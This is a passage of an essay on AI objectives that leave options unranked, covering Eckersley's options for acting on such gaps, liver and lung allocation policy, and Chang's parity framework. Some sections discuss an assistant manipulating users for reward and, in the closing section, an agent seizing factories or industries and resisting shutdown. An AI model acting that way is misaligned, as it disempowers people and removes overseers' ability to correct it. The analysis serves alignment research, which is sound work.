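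A more informative experiment would apply the small improvement test repeatedly. Researchers could ask a model many times to choose between A and B, in both orders, and then improve A in steps, with the model reliably preferring each version of A to the previous one. If its choices between A and B stayed evenly split through several steps, neither indifference nor limited discernment would explain this well. The experiment would still show only how the model chooses, and Wang thinks incommensurability also depends on normative reflection, which behaviour alone can't reveal.

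Other researchers want to leave gaps in an AI's rankings deliberately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that carries out a series of instructions and can earn a reward of 9 on easy ones and 4 on hard ones. If its objective adds up rewards across instructions, it has an incentive to manipulate the user into giving easy ones. Following a proposal by Thornley, they suggest that the assistant should rank two histories only if both contain the same instructions at the same times. It would prefer earning 4 to earning 3 on a hard instruction, but it would rank neither result against earning 9 on an easy one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale.

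Thornley and several co-authors have trained simple agents in small simulated grids, aiming for agents with no preference about how long an episode lasts. An agent's reward depends on the share it collects of the coins available for the episode length it chose, and the reward shrinks if the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to vary the length at random. Because the reward depends on shares, adding coins to the longer episodes gives an agent no reason to choose them more often, which is how an agent with a gap between episode lengths should behave. But the agents learned this by maximising a single number that rewards variety. Their random choices could reflect either a gap or a complete preference ranking that favours mixing the lengths over many episodes.

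## What an AI system does with unranked options

An AI system whose objective leaves two options unranked may still have to act on one of them. Eckersley lists six things it could do and thinks none is ideal. They differ in who settles the conflict and by what standard.

| What the system does | Who settles the conflict | By what standard |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Whoever decided what counts as doing nothing | None, since the default outcome simply happens |
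| Asks a person | The person, and whoever chose that person | The person's judgement |
| Chooses at random | The developer who set the odds | Chance |
| Treats the options as equally good | The developer | Whatever minor consideration comes next |
| Searches for a clearly better option | Nobody, if the search succeeds | Comparisons on which every ranking in the set agrees |
| Researches the question | Whoever does the research | Evidence and argument |

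Doing nothing has an outcome too, so it isn't a neutral choice. Suppose a system plans the island settlement with a critical range from 0 to 12, and can't rank ten people at 20 against the same ten plus ten more at 8. Doing nothing leaves the island empty, which has a value of 0 at every critical level. The first settlement has a value of at least 80 and the second at least 40, so doing nothing is worse than either. In other cases inaction is unranked against the alternatives, and the system has no more reason to choose it than to choose any of them. Inaction solves the problem only when it is better than every alternative, in which case the system already had a best option.

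A system that holds back when in doubt, on the grounds that causing harm is worse than allowing it, is following a moral principle and is no longer neutral between the options. Eckersley concedes that rules for acting on uncertain objectives will sometimes violate the conditions of an impossibility theorem, "at least by inaction".

He is more optimistic about choosing at random. If a system draws only from options with reasonable support, its violations will not systematically favour one objective over another. But the odds depend on how the developer lists the options. A system that picks with equal probability from three nearly identical large settlements and one small one will choose a large settlement three quarters of the time. A series of random choices can also end in a dominated outcome, as in the money pump.

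Treating unranked options as equally good lets a trivial difference determine the choice. If a health service counts a fairer policy and a policy with fewer deaths as exactly tied, it will adopt whichever one saves a dollar on paperwork.

When options are unranked because we don't know enough, research can let us rank them. No complete ranking meets every condition of an impossibility theorem, so research can't find one, but it might give us grounds for abandoning one of the conditions.

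### Asking a person

Eckersley also suggests a mixed rule for systems that assign a probability to each complete ranking. The system takes the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise requests supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, it would act on a 70–30 split but request supervision for a 55–45 split. If it gave equal probability to the three rankings of A, A+ and B described earlier, each population would have a one-third chance of being best, and the system would request supervision whatever the margin.

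The person it asks may have the same conflicting intuitions as everyone else. Suppose she thinks that A+ is at least as good as A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. If the system assumes that her ranking is transitive, it will ask only two questions and infer the third answer:

- If it asks about A and A+ and then about A+ and B, it will infer that B is better than A.
- If it asks about A and B and then about A+ and B, it will infer that A is better than A+.
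- If it asks about A and A+ and then about A and B, it will infer that A+ is better than B.

Each inference contradicts what she would have said. The order of the questions determines which of her judgements the system overrides, and the developer probably chose that order without thinking about population ethics. Asking all three questions would at least show that her judgements form a cycle, but somebody would still have to decide which one to reject.

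### Allocating livers and lungs

People do better when they can see the whole range of options and have time to discuss them. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, the study Wang uses as an example, gave officials this kind of help. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues simulated seven types of policy using American records from 2010 and 2011, and averaged each policy's results over 20 runs.

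One type gives most patients a score equal to their medical urgency minus λ times their distance from the donor hospital. Urgency is the patient's score on a standard scale for liver disease. Here is how the choice of λ affects two imaginary patients, one with an urgency of 35 who is 400 nautical miles away and one with an urgency of 30 who is 50 miles away:

| λ | Score of the sicker patient | Score of the nearer patient | Who gets the first offer |
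|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 30 | The sicker patient |
| 0.01 | 31 | 29.5 | The sicker patient |
| 0.02 | 27 | 29 | The nearer patient |

Once λ is fixed, the rule ranks all the patients and breaks ties in favor of whoever has waited longer. The ranking of the policies themselves is incomplete, but it let the researchers discard any policy that another one dominated.

Discarding dominated policies can save lives without anyone having to decide how many deaths a more equal system is worth. In a separate simulation, *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* found that a score-based policy reduced deaths over three years from 7,771 to 7,679 compared with the existing rules, and cut the average distance livers travelled from 273 to 264 nautical miles. Whether the new policy dominates still depends on which measures we include, because livers for the most urgent patients travelled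 further under it. If we counted that distance separately, neither policy would dominate the other.

Better predictions are another way to find a clearly better option. Bertsimas and colleagues report that simulated deaths fell by 418 a year when a machine-learned estimate of each patient's risk replaced the usual urgency scale and the regional boundaries stayed the same.

After these improvements, the remaining policies still involve trade-offs. Under a design called acuity circles, hospitals offer livers to the sickest patients in wider and wider circles around the donor before moving on to less urgent patients. A rival design with two broader circles gives more priority to patients nearby. In simulations described in *Liver Circle-Based Allocation*, acuity circles did more to reduce regional differences in how sick patients were when they received a transplant, but required longer journeys.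 The board of the national transplant network chose acuity circles in December 2018. Officials introduced them in May 2019, withdrew them within days because of a lawsuit, and brought them back in February 2020 after a federal court allowed it.

Some of the same researchers later helped to design a national policy for allocating donor lungs. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, describes how the policy gives each patient a weighted sum of points for urgency, expected survival after a transplant, distance, biological disadvantages such as a rare blood type, and being a child or a former living donor. There was broad agreement about what should count, and the main dispute was over the weights. The transplant committee used software to see what different weights would lead to. It published a proposal for comment in August 2021, the board approved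 the proposal that December, and the policy took effect in March 2023. The researchers' simulations predicted 62 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, and an independent simulation predicted 87.

In both cases, the incomplete objective narrowed the choice and showed the trade-offs of each remaining policy, but it did not settle which one officials should choose. Federal regulations require them to share organs over as wide an area as feasible and to seek the best use of each organ, but these rules are too imprecise to fix the weights. The researchers also influenced the choice somewhat, because the committee adopted values for transport and children's priority that their analysis had identified as "critical" points.

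The officials settled the trade-offs by adopting a complete ranking of patients. When a lung becomes available, the computer compares a child's priority with another patient's urgency using weights the committee has already chosen.

### Decisions that change the system

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, wants people to decide hard cases as they arise. She argues that if we face uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, nothing about the options themselves makes it wrong to toss a coin. If two options are on a par, however, tossing a coin is never justified by how they compare, though it might be justified by something else, such as a lack of time. A machine should therefore recognise parity as a distinct result. Under her Parity Framework:

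1. The system compares the options and flags any that are on a par.
2. People consider the values at stake and commit themselves to one of the options.
3. Their decision changes how the system ranks options in future.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, gives the example of a hiring committee that helps shape the algorithm by deciding between two differently qualified candidates. We can illustrate this with weights. Suppose a university's system gives research a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and teaching the rest. One candidate is ten points better at research and the other is ten points better at teaching, so the system can't rank them. The committee commits to research and appoints the first candidate. Only research weights above 0.5 rank that candidate first, so the system drops the others.

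The next year, one candidate is 11 points better at research and another is 10 points better at teaching. The original weights would have left them unranked, but all the remaining weights rank the researcher higher, so the system doesn't consult the committee. If the committee had committed itself to teaching in the first year, the system would have kept only weights below 0.5. Some of those rank the researcher higher and others the teacher, so the system would have consulted the committee again. Whether the system treats a choice as hard therefore depends on which cases came up earlier and who was on the committee.

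Each commitment also removes some of the gaps that let an incomplete ranking avoid an impossibility theorem. If the committee kept making commitments, the range of weights could narrow towards a single value, and the system would then have a complete ranking.

Not every decision should have this effect. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI explains Chang's distinction between committing and drifting. If someone drifts into a relationship without committing to it, the partner remains on a par with the alternatives. Similarly, if the hiring committee merely drifts towards the researcher, the system has no reason to give research more weight in future. But the appointment looks the same either way, so the committee would have to tell the system whether it had committed or drifted, and it might not know.

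In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interviewer asks Chang whether ignoring parity would do much harm, since a machine would go wrong only in hard cases. She compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of their choices need be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. Her comparison gives a good reason to let people make their own hard choices. It is less relevant to organ allocation, where officials are deciding about other people's lives rather than who they themselves will become.

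The idea is at an early stage. The Oxford project was due to last a year and use simplified models. Chang admits that redesigning AI systems to recognise parity will be expensive.

### Speed, volume and legitimacy

An AI system often has no time to ask a person to choose between unranked options. Wang points out that a self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk, and that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. He thinks the same is probably true of automated trading and of some medical and military systems. People can still choose the trade-offs in advance, as the lung committee did, but that can be slow. One redesign of the American kidney policy took about ten years, during which officials simulated more than 30 options.

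The number of cases can be a problem even when none is urgent. Suppose a service makes a million recommendations a day and flags one in a hundred for review. At five minutes each, the reviews would take more than 800 hours a day, the work of about a hundred full-time staff. Tired reviewers might approve whatever appears first on the screen. Eckersley already worried about decision-support tools that people are too reluctant to question.

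How many cases people have to review depends on when the system asks them. It could ask whenever the developer's written principles conflict, which, according to Wang, is how Buyl and his colleagues define the cases that call for discretion. But principles also conflict in easy cases, so a system that asked about every conflict would waste most of its reviewers' time. It would be more useful to ask only when reasonable ways of weighing the principles give different answers, though someone would have to decide which ways are reasonable.

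A model trained on written principles may also have no unranked options to report. Wang notes that developers settle the trade-offs between principles during training, when they build a reward model that gives each answer a single score. The discretion then belongs to the developers and to the people or models that compared the answers. Counting how often an agent stops to ask therefore doesn't show how often it faces unranked options. It may stop because it lacks a password or an instruction, or continue through a hard choice because its training has already ranked the options.

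The people the system asks also need the authority to decide. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that crowdsourced judgements, human feedback and written constitutions all fail to give an AI system's controversial moral outputs enough political legitimacy. Adding a reviewer doesn't answer this objection if the company chose the reviewer. LaCroix similarly suggests in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. The American transplant network has a better claim to legitimacy than most companies, since patients and donor families take part, the public can comment, and people can go to court.

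A reviewer who decides the flagged cases also enters the process late, with no say over which objectives the developers included or which cases the system flags. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) uses Chang's work to examine dilemmas in the design and training of AI systems as well as in their deployment.

### The Resolution Problem

If people can't decide a case and a random choice would be inappropriate, the system might settle the conflict itself. Wang argues that current systems can't do this the way people can, which he calls the Resolution Problem. By his definition, someone resolves a hard choice only by coming to prefer one option through deliberation. Sartre's student could do so by reconsidering what matters most to him, which would change him as a person. A machine that tosses a coin or uses a fixed weighted sum selects an option without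 resolving the choice in this sense.

Some systems already modify their own reward models to a limited extent. Wang replies that they do so under higher-level learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. To resolve hard choices as we do, a system would have to revise its objectives with more independence than that, and he gives several reasons for caution:

- The system might adopt goals that conflict with ours. It would need to adjust its objectives only within limits, but it may be hard to set those limits.
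- Some trade-offs may be for people to make, even if machines could make them competently.
- Changing objectives would make the system's decisions harder to explain.

The main argument against letting an AI system choose randomly between unranked options is accountability. A random choice breaks the causal link between an agent's values and its actions, so if we ever want to hold an AI system responsible for its hard choices, it will have to resolve them. Wang admits that this is "a big 'if'". The argument gives us little reason to build systems that resolve hard choices now, because we can already hold the developer responsible for deciding that the system should toss a coin.

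A further difficulty is that the system's original objectives left the options unranked, so they can't determine which revision it should make. If it revises them according to a higher-level objective that favours one option, that objective already ranked the pair. If no higher-level objective favours either option, the revision is as arbitrary as a coin toss. People face the same difficulty, and Chang answers that a commitment creates a new reason. She denies that machines can do this. Even if they could, the people affected by a decision might not accept a machine's commitment to its new values as a justification.

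### Uncertain objectives and the pursuit of power

Eckersley hopes that uncertain objectives would also make powerful AI systems safer. Many researchers worry that almost any goal would give such a system a reason to disempower people, because people might interfere with the goal. Eckersley connects this danger with moral certainty, which he also sees behind totalitarian politics, and proposes two conjectures:

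- Powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disempower others in all or almost all cases.
- Powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so, unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the one about uncertain objectives has a simple problem. If every ranking in the set favours gaining resources at other people's expense, so does the unanimous ranking. Suppose an agent's options have one score for output and another for leaving people in control, and the weight on output runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

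| Option | Output | Human control | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the resources it was given | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take over a factory | 20 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Take over an industry | 30 | 0 | 12 | 18 |

Taking over the factory is unranked against using only the given resources, but taking over the industry is better under every weight, as it would be with any output above 25. The set of weights therefore offers the least protection against the most capable agents, which have the most to gain from taking control. A ranking that gave human control absolute priority would block every takeover, but the protection would come from that priority rather than from the uncertainty.

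Even where the options are unranked, the agent may choose the takeover. If the factory is the only other option, both are maximal, so Sen's rule permits either. To prevent this, we could forbid the agent to depart from a default unless every ranking favours the departure. A single ranking that gives enough weight to human control could then block the takeover. The rule would also block many harmless improvements, and it would be only as safe as the default.

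Using probabilities in place of gaps in the ranking may not help either. If an agent gives equal probability to the weights 0.4 and 0.6, cannot learn more, and maximises expected value, it will behave exactly like an agent that is certain the weight is 0.5.

The exception in the conjecture may also cover the cases that worry people most. A person who can switch an agent off threatens nearly any goal the agent might have, and so fits Eckersley's description of a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. In that case, the conjecture gives no assurance that the agent will leave that person in control.

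Some later work supports narrower claims. Benavoli and colleagues have a result about a robot that can defer to its supervisor, but it depends on the robot treating the supervisor's choices as evidence about what to do. Thornley's approach relies on which options the agent leaves unranked rather than on general uncertainty. An agent with no preference between shorter and longer episodes has less reason to resist being switched off. But it may still prefer more resources to fewer within an episode of a given length, so it could have a reason to take them from people even if it never resists shutdown.
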